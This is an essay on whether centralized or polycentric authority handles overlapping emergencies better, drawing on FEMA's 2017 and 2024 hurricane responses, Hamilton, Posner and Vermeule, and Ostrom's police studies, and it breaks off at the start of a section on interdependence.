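# Centralized versus polycentric response when many crises arrive at once

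## What changes when several crises arrive together

In a centralized response to an emergency, a single person or body makes the final decision on most claims and actions. In a polycentric response, several centers with their own authority act under shared rules and take account of one another. Political scientists, economists and emergency managers have long disagreed about which works better. The disagreement is harder to settle when emergencies overlap, because the people, money and attention they all need must be divided among them.

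Concurrent crises are emergencies that overlap in time and draw on the same decision-makers or resources, whether or not one caused another. The 2017 hurricane season in the United States is a well-documented case. Hurricane Harvey struck Texas on August 25. Irma passed the Virgin Islands and Puerto Rico on September 6, then went on to Florida. Maria reached Puerto Rico on September 20. Wildfires burned in California in the same months. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which leads federal disaster response, already had 692 declared disasters open when Harvey arrived.

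One enormous hurricane might have needed as many people in total, but not in four places. In its after-action report on the season, FEMA (2018) put the staff required for a single incident of the most serious class at 6,630, more than it had at any one of the three storms. Its disaster workforce that August numbered 10,683, enough on paper for one such incident but not for two, which would have taken 13,260. It faced five in 2017, after only ten between 1997 and 2014. FEMA had also written its existing plans for one incident at a time.

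The shortage is worst for resources that can't be divided. An agency can spread its tarpaulins thinly over three states, but a team running the disaster response in Houston can't also run one in San Juan. FEMA had sixteen Incident Management Assistance Teams, the experts who lead the federal effort on the ground. On the day Hurricane Maria made landfall in Puerto Rico, FEMA had none left to send, so it moved some teams and put together others ad hoc. Such teams are a bottleneck because their limited capacity sets the pace of the whole response.

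The order in which crises arrive also matters. Federal Times (2018) quoted Chris Currie of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, as saying that FEMA had already sent most of its highly trained staff to Texas and Florida when Hurricane Maria hit. The effect looks somewhat smaller in FEMA's own figures. The share of certified staff was lower at first in Florida and the Caribbean, but the sites' averages over the whole period were within seven percentage points of each other. The lack of skill seems to have been general. GAO found that 54 percent of the staff deployed at the October peak were working in roles for which they did not hold the title "Qualified".

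Triage means deciding which competing claims on scarce resources to serve first, later or not at all. When crises come in a series, some of those claims are for disasters that have not happened yet. The American Red Cross knew that Hurricane Harvey had come before the peak of the season and held staff back for later storms, while shelters in Texas struggled to find qualified workers. The decision looked wise because two more major hurricanes followed within a month, but it would have looked like neglect of Texas if they had turned out to sea.

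As in 2017, major disasters came close together in 2024. Hurricanes Helene and Milton hit the Southeast less than two weeks apart, and on November 1, FEMA had 4 percent of its incident workforce free to deploy, according to GAO's *Disaster Assistance High-Risk Series*. In the group that helps survivors apply for aid, 9 of 2,585 people were free. GAO's *FEMA Workforce* (2026) reports 1,079 open disaster declarations in June 2026 and a FEMA staff of about 21,000 that April. Many of those declarations concern slow recovery from old disasters, so the count overstates the number of live emergencies, but recovery work ties up staff too.

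Helping one place can also harm another. The Environmental Protection Agency has no employees who work only on natural disasters, so it sends the coordinators who normally deal with oil and chemical spills. Officials told GAO that this creates backlogs in the spill work. After the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, the agency was ordered to clear household hazardous materials in 30 days, a job its officials would expect to take two to four months. It met the deadline, but by then a significant part of its response workforce had reached the yearly limit on overtime pay, with most of the year still to come.

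### When one crisis feeds another

In a compound emergency, concurrent crises are causally linked, so that each makes the others harder to handle. The 2017 disasters in Texas and California had little in common except their claims on FEMA, but those in Puerto Rico and Florida were more closely linked. About 179,000 people left Puerto Rico for the mainland between September and November, and FEMA made an agreement with Florida to support evacuees while the state was still recovering from Irma. FEMA reported that the supply of hotel rooms and similar shelter for survivors in Florida then shrank.

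Usage varies. The National Academies' *Compounding Disasters in Gulf Coast Communities 2020-2021* (2024) defines a "compounding disaster" as the result of concurrent, consecutive or overlapping events that weaken a community's ability to recover, whether or not one event affects another. Its "cascading disaster", in which an extreme event generates secondary ones, is closer to the causal sense. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. More staff and bigger stocks help when crises only compete for resources. When crises worsen each other, someone must also monitor the link between them, or a rule must cover it.

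Interdependence is the degree to which the right action in one task depends on what responders do in another. FEMA encountered it in the Caribbean. Its planners had expected at least one supply base, in Puerto Rico or the Virgin Islands, to survive a major hurricane. Goods for either territory could then flow through the other, but Hurricanes Irma and Maria hit the bases in both.

### Who decides, and who can take the decision back

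A decision right is the recognized authority to settle a given question. Someone may hold it outright or by delegation, which means that a center granted the authority and can take it back. A government that lets its regional offices make most of the choices has a delegated system, not a polycentric one, however independent the offices look.

FEMA's regional offices normally support operations in the field. Shortly after Maria struck, the agency's leadership moved that job for Puerto Rico and the Virgin Islands from the New York regional center to headquarters, along with some of the regional staff. Agency policy allowed the transfer even though the storm had not hit the New York center. After Harvey, by contrast, 34 states and one territory helped Texas under mutual aid agreements, which let states send each other people and equipment but leave each state to decide whether to send them.

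Some arrangements mix the two. Texas agreed with FEMA to provide housing services on the agency's behalf, which is delegation, but part of the purpose was to let the state use its own legal authority to find the houses.

The Center for the Study of Federalism makes the same distinction in constitutional terms, noting that a higher body that has decentralized authority can recentralize it on its own at any time. According to the Center's *Noncentralization* (2006), the political scientist Daniel Elazar coined "noncentralization" in the 1960s for systems with several centers of power, none of which can legitimately centralize or decentralize the system by itself. "Polycentric", a word made familiar by Elinor Ostrom's theory of shared governance, expresses much the same idea in fields outside constitutional law.

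"Centralized" is still a loose word because it covers four separable things: who sets priorities, who holds the resources, who holds the information and who carries out the work. In 1835, Alexis de Tocqueville separated two of these when he argued that modern democracies should make policy in the national government and leave its administration to regional and local ones. Prud'homme argues in *The Dangers of Decentralization* that the real choice is usually which functions to decentralize and how several levels of government can produce one service jointly, rather than whether to decentralize in general.

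Emergency power supply in the United States is an example of the mixture. Normally the state or territory ranks the sites that need a generator and supplies most of the information about them. FEMA provides federal generators, and in Puerto Rico the Army Corps of Engineers installed them. FEMA describes the general pattern as "federally supported, state-managed, and locally executed". After Hurricane Maria, FEMA took a larger part in setting priorities because the territory's government could not do it alone, but the usual flow of information from the territory broke down. With 95 percent of cell towers out of service, federal agencies still did not know the status of 37 of the island's 69 hospitals a week after landfall.

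### Three regions and one reserve

To illustrate the trade-offs, suppose storms hit three regions in one week: the Coast, the Valley and the Hills. A national depot holds 30 generators, and 10 crews can each install one a day. Power is out at 24 sites on the Coast, 12 in the Valley and 6 in the Hills, so 42 sites need generators. Of these, 22 are urgent because they are hospitals or water pumps: 14 on the Coast, 6 in the Valley and 2 in the Hills. Each urgent site has enough backup fuel for two days.

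Suppose the depot serves callers in order. The Hills, where the phones work, call first and ask for fifteen generators, six for their sites and nine in case things get worse. The Valley takes the other fifteen, but three of those are duplicates because the regional government and the water company both listed the same pumping stations. The Coast cannot get a call through. As a result, twelve generators sit idle while fourteen urgent sites have no power.

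A common decision-maker who sees all the claims together can remove duplicate claims and claims for spares, then send the first twenty-two machines to the urgent sites, most of which are on the Coast. If she knows everything on the first morning, the crews reach twenty of those sites before the fuel runs out and the last two on the third day. If she needs two days to collect and check the lists, no urgent site gets its machine before its fuel runs out, although all have power again by the end of the fifth day.

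In the polycentric version, each region keeps its own ten generators. The Coast has four crews and the other regions have three each. All the regions have agreed beforehand to send spare generators to urgent sites that lack one. Crews start work in every region on the first morning. The Hills have four generators to spare, and the Coast needs exactly four more for its urgent sites.

| Arrangement | Urgent sites powered in time (of 22) | Urgent sites powered in the end | Idle machines |
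|---|---|---|---|
| Depot serves callers in order | 8 | 8 | 12 |
| Common decision-maker, full knowledge at once | 20 | 22 | 0 |
| Common decision-maker, two days of checking | 0 | 22 | 0 |
| Regional stocks, spares lent under the rule | 16 | 22 | 0 |
| Regional stocks, the Hills keep their spares | 16 | 18 | 4 |

This example uses numbers chosen to count against the slow decision-maker. If the sites had five days of backup fuel, she would reach every urgent one in time, and there would be no case against her. The result in the last row depends on whether the Hills keep their promise when another storm may be coming, and nobody in that arrangement can overrule them.

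The common decision-maker poses two further risks that are not in the table. First, her list may include a hospital on the Coast but not the collapsed bridge on the only road to it, even though any driver in the town could have told her about the collapse. Second, she may favor the Valley because her party needs its votes. That would be capture, the use of public authority to benefit those who hold it or have privileged access to it. A region with a friend at the depot would also benefit under first-come service, but the friend would not control all thirty machines.

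The allocation of generators in Puerto Rico fit this pattern fairly closely. FEMA had 695 in stock when Maria hit, 73 of them already on the island. By the end of November, roughly 1,400 facilities had asked for one, and FEMA and its partners judged that only several hundred needed it. A first-come depot cannot do that kind of screening. But FEMA ran short of small generators and sometimes installed machines larger than the site required, which used up the stock faster. After it had supplied 14 hospitals and 16 diagnostic and treatment centers, it had difficulty ranking requests from lesser medical facilities. A local doctor's knowledge would probably have helped most in those cases. All this comes from FEMA's review of its own work, however, and nobody can say how a dispersed arrangement would have done on the same island with the phones out.

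### What the dispute is about

AI has revived the question. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI able to do research would drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade. They expect this to force many hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession, while people would decide little faster than they do now. An intelligence explosion is a period of very fast technological progress caused by AI systems doing AI research.

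Much of the disagreement between advocates of one center and advocates of many is about speed. A single authority can give orders without bargaining first, but claims can also reach it faster than it can settle them, so everyone waits. The two sides also disagree about knowledge, because the center sees all the claims but few of the local circumstances, while people on the spot know their own circumstances but see few of the other claims. They dispute whether shared rules can get scarce stock to the worst hit when its holder would rather keep it, or whether that takes someone with the right to command. They also dispute who gains from that right, and whether many small authorities are harder to capture than one large one or just harder to monitor.

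Emergency powers are legal authority that becomes available, or free of normal checks, when a government declares an emergency. Critics of centralization fear a ratchet, in which authority grows during a crisis and afterwards shrinks by less than it grew. This fear is more pressing when crises overlap, because the next emergency may begin before anyone has given back the powers from the last.

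## The case for concentrating authority

Fear of concentrated power was common when Americans were deciding whether to ratify the Constitution, and some thought a vigorous executive had no place in a republic. Alexander Hamilton replied in *The Federalist 70* (1788) that a republic needs one to repel foreign attacks, administer the laws steadily and protect liberty against faction. He considered unity the first ingredient of a vigorous executive because he thought one man would generally act more decisively, secretly and quickly than any larger group.

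Hamilton thought a constitution could destroy the unity of the executive in two ways, by giving the same power to two or more equals or by making one man seek the consent of a council. Either way, he expected colleagues to quarrel, partly from rivalry and partly because people often oppose a plan they had no part in making. He thought this friction was useful in a legislature, where it helps to check the majority and should stop once a law has passed. But it hampers an executive's measures until the work is finished, even "in the most critical emergencies of the state".

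Hamilton's historical evidence is thin, as he more or less admits, and one of his examples suggests a limit to the argument. Rome had two consuls of equal rank, and he found it astonishing that they did not quarrel more. Part of his explanation is that, once the empire had grown, they divided the government by lot, with one running the city and its surroundings and the other commanding in the more distant provinces. So the harm he describes comes from giving two people the same decision right, and dividing the decisions between them can apparently avoid it.

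In its worst emergencies, Rome also gave a single dictator absolute power. In *Constitutional Dictatorship*, Clinton Rossiter (1948) studied that office and the crisis governments of modern democracies, including Germany between 1919 and 1933. He assumed that the democratic state is "essentially designed to function under normal, peaceful conditions" (quoted in Ogden, 1949, *Book Reviews and Notices*) and often can't cope with a great national crisis. Rossiter called it an inescapable truth that no form of government can survive if it rules out dictatorship when the life of the nation is at stake.

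Rossiter proposed specific criteria by which citizens and Congress could judge any use of emergency power, and he expected a rapid return to normal government once the crisis was over. That return is hard to manage when a war, an epidemic and a bank panic overlap, because someone has to work out which powers belonged to which emergency.

### Why legislatures and courts come late

Such criteria are of little use unless someone outside the executive can apply them in time. The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue in *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State* (2009) that legislatures and courts usually can't, because both "come too late" (a phrase from the German jurist Carl Schmitt). Before a crisis, legislators know little about it and have little reason to spend time on it, because no party gains much from a law about a distant danger. Once it has begun, they are too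 numerous and their procedures too slow to manage it. Courts have to wait until someone sues. By the time they give a final ruling, the emergency measure has already worked or failed, and until then judges lack the information to second-guess it.

One of Posner and Vermeule's two main cases is the American response to the attacks of September 11, 2001. The White House asked Congress for open-ended power to deter and pre-empt terrorism. Within days Congress had narrowed this to force against those who had aided the attacks, which was still a very broad grant. Congress also put an expiry date on parts of the Patriot Act, which widened the government's powers of search and surveillance, but in 2005 it renewed most of those parts, largely for good. Posner and Vermeule say that in the usual bargain, the executive asks to take three steps forward and Congress lets it take two. The Supreme Court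 did not rule on the merits of the president's counterterrorism powers until 2004. It ruled against the government in 2006 and 2008 but did not order anyone's release.

This is mainly a claim about what is feasible. Posner and Vermeule think it pointless to ask which institution ought to manage a crisis before asking which ones can. They also say what would have refuted them, such as a law passed after the attacks restricting the president's power in future security emergencies. But two steps out of three leave room for argument about how weak Congress is. Aziz Huq (2012), in *Binding the Executive (by Law or by Politics)*, points out that Congress attached conditions to spending bills that stopped President Obama from emptying the prison at Guantánamo Bay. That came years after the attacks, so it shows that legislators can block a president on a matter of security, but not that they can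 act fast.

On this theory, politics restrains the executive, because presidents want re-election, popularity and a reputation for telling the truth. Posner and Vermeule note that the Bush administration claimed power to defy statutes after 2001 but deferred to Congress in the bank rescue of 2008. They attribute much of the difference to the popularity and credibility it had lost in between.

### Four arguments

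The case for concentration contains at least four separate arguments, and a reader can accept one without the others.

1. Ranking: The claims exceed the supply. Claimants won't reliably give way to one another. So someone must have the right to decide who waits.
2. Spillover: Each responder looks after the people it answers to. Some of what it does harms other people. So someone who answers to all of them must be able to stop it.
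3. Blame: Officials take more care when the public can punish failure. The public can punish failure only if it knows who failed. So one identifiable person should decide.
4. Delay: Some harms grow by the hour. Agreement among several people takes time. So one person should be free to decide whenever waiting would cost more than the mistakes it would prevent.

Hamilton argues that dividing executive power delays action and makes it harder to assign blame. Posner and Vermeule argue mostly that the executive can act faster and has better information than the other branches. When crises overlap, the most important arguments are that a central authority can rank them and can account for how the response to one affects the others.

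The officer in charge of a single disaster can usually rank the competing claims on resources herself. When two unrelated disasters happen at once, each officer can rank only the claims from her own, and neither has much reason to yield. Claims from different disasters are also harder to compare. When the Environmental Protection Agency moved its coordinators from oil and chemical spills to the Los Angeles fires, nobody at either site was well placed to judge whether the move was worth it. A rule agreed beforehand can settle some of these conflicts, but only those its drafters foresaw.

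Still, the ranking argument supports only a common decision-maker for the resources that claimants share. In the example of the three regions, she needs to control the generators and crews, but not the hospitals. Her authority does tend to grow, because generators are useless without fuel, trucks and an open road. If she must allocate those too, she is close to deciding everything. The best case for extending the ranking argument to full concentration probably rests on this dependence among resources.

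Airline security before 2001 shows how separate responders can fail when harm spills over to others. Pasquale (2011), in *Two Crises, One Response*, recalls that the United States relied on the Federal Aviation Administration, local police and the airlines to cooperate in preventing hijackings. Officials assumed that a hijacking would kill at most the plane's passengers, and that each body therefore had enough reason to invest in prevention. But an airline that skimps on checks bears a good part of the losses only if the dead are its own customers, and a far smaller part if hijackers fly the plane into an office tower.

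Bank runs have a similar structure. A depositor who hears a bad rumor is prudent to take her money out, but her withdrawal gives the next depositor a reason to do the same. As Posner and Vermeule explain, enough withdrawals can bring down a bank that had no underlying problem. The bank can stop the run by borrowing from other banks. But if all the banks face runs at once, they cannot lend to each other.

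That exception matters for concurrent crises generally. Mutual aid is a kind of insurance, and it works poorly when everyone needs help at once. If storms had also hit the states that helped Texas after Hurricane Harvey, those states would have had less to send and better reasons to hoard. Crises in a compound emergency also affect one another, as with Florida's hotel rooms.

A central authority set up to manage spillovers may need power only over the particular thing that spills over. A lender of last resort can support every bank without running any of them, and airports can follow a common standard for screening passengers without having a single owner. The case for a broader mandate is strongest when nobody can list the spillovers in advance, which is often true of compound emergencies.

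### Blame and delay

Hamilton thought one of the weightiest objections to a plural executive was that it "tends to conceal faults, and destroy responsibility". A single officeholder cannot claim that a council overruled him, but New York's governor shared the power of appointment with one. After a scandalous appointment, the governor blamed the council's members, they blamed him for the nomination, and the public never learned whose influence had decided it.

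He also denied that a council protects liberty. He argued that the public watches one man closely, while a clever leader can combine the influence of a small group's members. He approvingly quoted the maxim that "the executive power is more easily confined when it is one". But by his own account, this applies to groups small enough to conspire. He had in mind councils of six to a dozen, and fifty state governments are much harder to draw into one plot.

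The argument from blame requires only that one person be responsible for each decision, and different people can be responsible for different decisions. If only the mayor can order an evacuation, everybody knows whom to blame for a late one. Overlapping crises may even count against putting one person in charge of everything, because voters who think a president handled the hurricane well and the epidemic badly have only one vote to express both opinions. The exception is choosing between crises, which does require a single person in charge. Only someone with the authority to send FEMA's incident management teams to any of the stricken places could properly be held responsible for the lack of one when Hurricane Maria reached Puerto Rico.

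A little arithmetic makes the argument from delay more precise. Suppose that a decision made now has probability *p* of being wrong, that *d* days of consultation would lower this to *q*, that a wrong decision costs *L*, and that each day of waiting costs *c*. Then it is better to act at once if

*c* × *d* > (*p* − *q*) × *L*.

If two days of consultation cut the chance of error from 30 to 10 percent, and an error would kill 100 people, consultation prevents 20 deaths on average. It is worthwhile unless the delay causes more than 10 deaths a day.

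Posner and Vermeule complain that critics of hasty emergency laws overlook the left side of this comparison. They are right that a crisis raises it. After the 2001 attacks, for example, another attack might have been imminent. But a crisis can also raise *L*, especially when nobody can undo the decision, so urgency alone doesn't settle the matter.

The need for speed is a good argument against making several people agree before anyone acts, which is the arrangement Hamilton was attacking, but it doesn't always favor a single decision-maker. Ten mayors who can each order an evacuation without waiting for one another may act faster than one official handling ten requests. The Roman consuls Hamilton cited could also act quickly because neither had to wait for the other, with one in Rome and the other in the provinces.

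The arguments about ranking and spillover support a common arbiter with authority over what the crises share, while those about blame and delay support clear individual authority over each task. None of the four alone requires one decision-maker for everything. They come closest to requiring one when the tasks are so interdependent that no one can settle one task without settling the others.

### When the executive controls the information

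The main objection is to the claim that politics can replace law as a restraint on the executive. Voters restrain an executive by judging its conduct, but in an emergency much of what they know about that conduct comes from the executive itself, which keeps some of it secret. Concentrated authority therefore weakens the check that is supposed to make it safe, partly because it allows secrecy, one of the virtues on Hamilton's list.

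Posner and Vermeule (2007) concede in *The Credible Executive* that the public has no simple way to tell a good executive from a bad one, because the bad one can say all the same things. They argue that this hurts good presidents too, since voters who can't tell the difference may withhold powers they would like to grant.

Their solution is for a president to build trust by doing things that would hurt a bad president more than a good one. He can appoint members of the other party, set up independent commissions, make decisions more openly or accept strict liability for abuses. During the Second World War, Franklin Roosevelt had Republican secretaries of war and the navy, who had inside information and could have raised the alarm if they thought his strategy had strayed too far from the public interest. A president who lies also risks exposure, which would make it harder for him to get the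 next thing he wants. But actions that build trust usually reduce the president's control.

Huq finds several weaknesses in this answer. A badly motivated president has little reason to send the signals, so they do least to restrain the most dangerous presidents. Even a sincere president could give up control in a harmless area today and use the trust he gains to do something abusive later, and voters would have to keep track of such trades. Several crises at once would presumably give them more to track. Popularity also does not protect people whom the majority is willing to harm. The internment of Japanese Americans had broad public support and the approval of Congress.

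Most damagingly, Huq questions why a president would need credibility at all. If Congress and the law can't constrain him, he has little use for trust between elections, and a second-term president doesn't face another election. Posner and Vermeule answer that he still needs money and new statutes from Congress. Huq observes that legal limits then provide some of the constraint that the theory attributes to politics. The reply does show how an honest executive can earn trust. But it restrains a dishonest one only where somebody else has the information to notice missing signals and the legal right to refuse his requests.

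Posner and Vermeule also think people overrate the danger of dictatorship. In *Tyrannophobia* (2009) they call this fear irrational, because the United States has never had a dictatorship or come close to one, and they say it hinders needed reforms. Vermeule cites a finding by Adam Przeworski and his collaborators that no democracy with an average income above about $6,000 a head in 1995 dollars had slid into authoritarianism. The United States is far richer than that, and Germany before Hitler was poorer. This is fairly reassuring about the survival of elections in rich countries, but less so about what a government may do between elections, since the United States was an established democracy when it interned Japanese Americans.

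## The case for many centers of decision

The theory of polycentric government began with the problem of the many small governments around American cities. In the mid-twentieth century, most scholars of the subject thought this arrangement chaotic and wanted a single government for each metropolitan area. Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren replied in 1961 that the number of governments could not settle the question. They called an area polycentric if it had many centers of decision that were formally independent of each other, and said that only observation could show whether those centers worked as a system. The centers might do so by taking one another into account as competitors, by making contracts and cooperating, or by using "central mechanisms to resolve conflicts", so the theory allowed for a center from the start.

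Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist married to Vincent, spent the next half century testing the idea. In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2009), which the *American Economic Review* published in 2010, she recalled that early studies of California's water industry had found small and medium-sized cities better than large ones at tracking performance and costs. The studies also found that residents who disliked the services could move to another city, and that a small city could hire a larger producer and later replace it, a choice that a neighborhood inside a big city did not have. This arrangement separates the decision to provide a service from the work of producing it, so a town can decide how much policing it wants and still have the county test its evidence.

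### What makes several centers a system

A system of many governments is fragmented rather than polycentric unless it meets four conditions. Each center must hold its authority outright, not by delegation. The centers' jurisdictions must overlap, so that more than one can lawfully help the same people. The centers must share some rules about what they owe one another. They must also all accept a way of settling conflicts, such as a court.

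The three storm-struck regions in the earlier example have nobody to decide whether the Hills may count their last four machines as a necessary reserve. Appointing an arbitrator in advance would make the arrangement more polycentric.

*A Polycentric Approach for Addressing Wicked Social Problems* (2025) applies the theory to problems that have no clear definition or right answer. It distinguishes polycentric systems from purely decentralized ones with the example of American schools, where teachers know their pupils but state and federal departments have more money and experts. It also acknowledges that badly designed rules can make a polycentric system worse than a centralized one. Less helpfully, it argues that even the Soviet Union was polycentric in practice, because nobody can fully control a whole country. If "polycentric" covers the Soviet Union, almost any success can count in favor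 of the theory, so a fair test requires checking whether a system meets the stricter conditions.

### The police studies

Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues tested the theory on police departments in the 1970s. Several national commissions had recommended getting rid of most small departments because they expected larger ones to be better and cheaper. *Using Citizen Surveys to Evaluate the Organization of Policing* (Whitaker, Ostrom and Parks, 1977) describes a series of studies that compared small and large departments, starting in Indianapolis.

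Speedway, Beech Grove and Lawrence were independent towns of 12,000 to 16,000 people, with 18 to 25 police officers each. The Indianapolis police had more than 1,100 officers and served nearly 500,000 people. The researchers matched each town with an adjacent Indianapolis neighborhood that had similar housing and living conditions. All six places were white, middle-class districts of single-family houses. The researchers then asked residents about their experience of crime and their opinion of the police.

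The big department did not do better on any measure. The people it served were victims of crime more often, got help less often, waited longer for it and saw less follow-up. But the towns also spent more on police, an average of $12.76 a head against an estimated $10.72 in the Indianapolis neighborhoods, and Whitaker and colleagues called the findings on efficiency ambiguous.

Other researchers got similar results in Grand Rapids and Nashville. They also checked whether small forces had won approval by being lenient, and found that police stopped residents at almost the same rate in each matched set of neighborhoods. Chicago's police spent about fourteen times as much per head as the police of two poor, black villages nearby, yet residents of similar Chicago neighborhoods were no more likely to report good experiences and were somewhat less likely to rate their police well.

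A more complex study in St. Louis compared 44 neighborhoods. The table groups them by the size of their police department and shows the share in each group that did better than average on some of the study's measures.

| Measure | 10 officers or fewer | 11 to 76 officers | 436 or 2,200 officers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer residents were victims of crime | 78% | 42% | 45% |
| More residents received police assistance | 33% | 67% | 36% |
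| More residents said police respond very rapidly | 33% | 79% | 9% |
| More residents rated the police outstanding | 44% | 67% | 9% |
| Fewer residents knew someone the police had mistreated | 44% | 46% | 63% |

These results favor medium-sized departments more than very small ones. The smallest departments were no better than the largest at giving assistance, and the large departments did better on mistreatment. An earlier re-analysis of a national survey also gave some support to consolidation. Metropolitan areas with fewer police jurisdictions tended to spend less for the same level of service, though the result reversed when the researchers counted jurisdictions per 100,000 residents.

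These studies were observational, and the sort of person who chooses to live in a small town may think better of its police. The Indianapolis study also had only three matched pairs. Still, in all five cities the large departments failed to show the general superiority that the commissions had assumed.

*Policing Metropolitan America* (Ostrom, Parks and Whitaker, 1977), the later and much broader study, covered 1,454 agencies in 80 small and medium-sized metropolitan areas, which had between 2 and 91 agencies each. The researchers found little duplication. Agencies that patrolled the same area usually divided the work by time of day, type of road or the kind of people they served. Small departments also had more officers on patrol per resident. At ten in the evening, the typical department with 5 to 10 officers had one on patrol for fewer than 2,400 residents, while the typical department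 with more than 150 had one for over 4,200. But the researchers warned that they had not shown that the extra patrols protected anyone.

Patrol and laboratory work needed different arrangements. Most agencies relied on others for training, chemical analysis of evidence and pre-trial detention. Most areas had only one place for pre-trial detention, according to *Patterns of Metropolitan Policing*, a longer account of the same project. Ostrom said in her Nobel lecture that areas where many agencies dealt directly with the public got more output from their resources, and so did areas where only a few agencies ran the radio communications and crime laboratories. This is probably because a laboratory stands idle unless many departments use it, whereas a patrol car is useful only on the streets it can reach. By that reasoning, the incident management teams that FEMA ran out of in 2017 are more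 like laboratories, because a single state seldom needs one.

Later efforts to apply the lesson of these studies more widely were disappointing. *Re-Evaluating Community Policing in a Polycentric System* (2016) argues that community policing was generally ineffective once many departments had adopted it, and attributes this to strategic dealings among federal, state and local agencies. That explanation fits Ostrom's theory, but another possibility is that what works in a town of 15,000 people doesn't work elsewhere.

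### What dispersal could add when crises overlap

The economist Friedrich Hayek made the best-known argument about local knowledge in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Many decisions depend on passing details, such as which machine is standing idle or which ship has room for more cargo. Nobody knows them all, and statistics sent to a central office omit most of them by lumping together things that differ in place or quality. Hayek concluded that people who know the circumstances directly should decide, especially when conditions change fast.

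Such people also need to know something about the rest of the world, and Hayek thought that prices could tell them. If a source of tin disappears, its price rises, and users everywhere economize without having to know why. In an emergency, this half of his solution often fails. Hospitals don't normally bid against each other for emergency generators, and most people would object if the richest one won. So when crises overlap, local centers should be good at using what they have but poor at judging what to give up, unless a rule or a shared list of needs does the job of the missing price. (Planners in Chile and the Soviet Union later tried the opposite approach, using computers to bring the knowledge to the center.)

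Many centers can also try different methods at once and copy whatever works. If each method independently has a 20 percent chance of success, a single authority that picks one will probably fail, but ten authorities trying different methods have about an 89 percent chance that at least one will succeed. The people served by the authorities that failed are no better off until those authorities notice and copy the success. Parallel trials should therefore help more in an epidemic that lasts for months than in a flood that lasts for days.

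Simultaneous experiments need results clear enough to compare. *A Polycentric Approach for Addressing Wicked Social Problems* recommends such experiments, but it defines wicked problems partly by their slow or misleading feedback. Experiments are least informative under those conditions, though trying several approaches might still be worthwhile as a hedge.

Redundancy means that when one center fails, another may be able to take over. If each of two centers has a 10 percent chance of being out of action, and their failures are unrelated, the chance that both are out is only 1 percent. If a single storm has a 5 percent chance of disabling both, the chance that both are out is at least 5 percent. So redundancy should help more when crises coincide by accident than in a compound emergency. FEMA's Caribbean supply bases, for example, couldn't back each other up. Redundancy also requires overlap,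 because a second center can't help much if it has no authority to serve the first one's people. Even without overlap, having separate centers keeps one center's bad decision from applying everywhere.

A service is contestable if people can challenge or replace those who run it. They can do this by moving away or ending a contract, but neither would improve the response to a hurricane within a week. An independent official can object faster. For example, a governor with her own hospital figures can dispute the president's on the same day. This partly addresses the worry about an executive who controls what the public knows. Such independent checks should matter more when crises overlap, because reporters and legislators have less time to examine each one. But two sets of official figures may leave the public unsure which to believe.

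Many services also need help from the people they serve. Police, for example, can't investigate a burglary that nobody reports. Whitaker and colleagues suggested that small departments did better partly because officers on patrol met more residents and learned what they wanted. Residents' help should remain relatively available when crises coincide, because neighbors who clear a road in one town don't reduce the number available in another, whereas sending FEMA staff to one town leaves fewer for others. But residents may be dealing with damage to their own homes, and only evidence from real disasters can show how much they do.

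### Objections and replies

The most familiar objection is free riding. Suppose a spare generator costs $10,000 a year to keep and is worth $6,000 a year to each of three regions, because any of them could borrow it. Together they would gain $8,000 a year by keeping one, but no region would pay for it alone. Ostrom replied that people are better at solving such problems than standard theory predicts. In laboratory experiments, anonymous people who couldn't communicate took too much from a shared resource. When researchers let them talk, they took less and earned more in total, although nothing forced them to keep their word.

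Cooperation was normal among the police too. Roughly nine in ten patrol agencies in the 80 areas gave or received emergency assistance outside their own jurisdictions, though most of that help presumably came from neighbors who could spare it.

Unequal capacity is a harder objection to answer. The Chicago comparison shows that poor villages can run a respectable police force on very little money, but that doesn't mean they can afford a reserve of pumps and generators. A higher government can send grants or take over some of the work, as FEMA did in Puerto Rico, and defenders of polycentric systems generally accept such help. But when several poor places need it in the same week, the higher government again faces the problem of ranking their needs.

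Hamilton's complaint that shared power conceals faults also applies here. The police studies partly answer it, because most departments seemed to know which services they were responsible for and where. But they had learned this through daily routine, and a compound emergency creates tasks that nobody has assigned, such as finding beds in Florida for evacuees from another disaster.

Responsibility for drinking water was badly blurred in Flint, Michigan, which had several levels of government but little of what makes a system polycentric. Its water came under the same mixture of federal, state and local authority as New York City's, which had been an international model for decades. In 2014 Flint changed its water source without treating the new supply properly, and lead from old pipes got into the water. Residents complained for more than a year before officials switched back. A state-appointed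 manager who could overrule the elected council was running the city at the time, so voters had also lost their usual means of contesting the decision.

Good arrangements can also decay. Baldwin, Thiel, McGinnis and Kellner (2023), in *Empirical research on polycentric governance*, see a gap in research on how polycentric systems change over time and propose studying how outcomes feed back into the arrangements that produced them. That feedback can be destructive. If the Hills lend four generators and get them back broken, they will probably lend fewer next time, which gives the Coast a reason to hoard its own. Concurrent crises make this more likely because the next request may come before anyone has settled what is owed from the last one. Elinor Ostrom thought that communities managing a shared resource were likely to last only within a wider system that offered several ways to make decisions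 and resolve conflicts.

Reaching agreement also takes time. Three regions have only three pairs that might need to negotiate, but fifty states have 1,225. Defenders can reply, as with the ten mayors ordering evacuations, that independent centers can act on their own tasks without agreeing first. However, two centers that need the same road still have to agree.

### From years to hours

Most of the evidence for polycentric government comes from problems that develop slowly. The California water producers whom Elinor Ostrom studied were overdrawing a coastal basin, and seawater was seeping in. They met every month in a private association, faced each other in court, went to the legislature and eventually asked citizens to support a special district to replenish the basin. That process would be too slow for an emergency such as a hospital with only two days of fuel.

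The police studies are closer to emergency response because a patrol car may have to arrive within minutes. But the surveys measured ordinary service. The study of 80 areas counted the agencies that exchanged emergency help but did not test what happened when all of them needed it at once.

The evidence probably applies best to the work that centers do before a crisis. In quiet years, they can agree on who will lend what, who will settle disputes and when borrowed equipment must be returned, so that they can act within hours when a crisis comes. Ostrom's research gives fairly good grounds for thinking that independent groups can make such rules. It gives weaker grounds for thinking that they would keep them in the worst week of a crisis, because patients may die if a region lends its last generator, whereas a water company that pumps less loses money.

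## The conditional view: which tasks need a common decision-maker

Elinor Ostrom found that metropolitan areas did well with many police patrols but few crime laboratories. Organization theorists similarly argued that no structure suits every task, and the right one depends on how closely the tasks are tied together.

### Three kinds of interdependence

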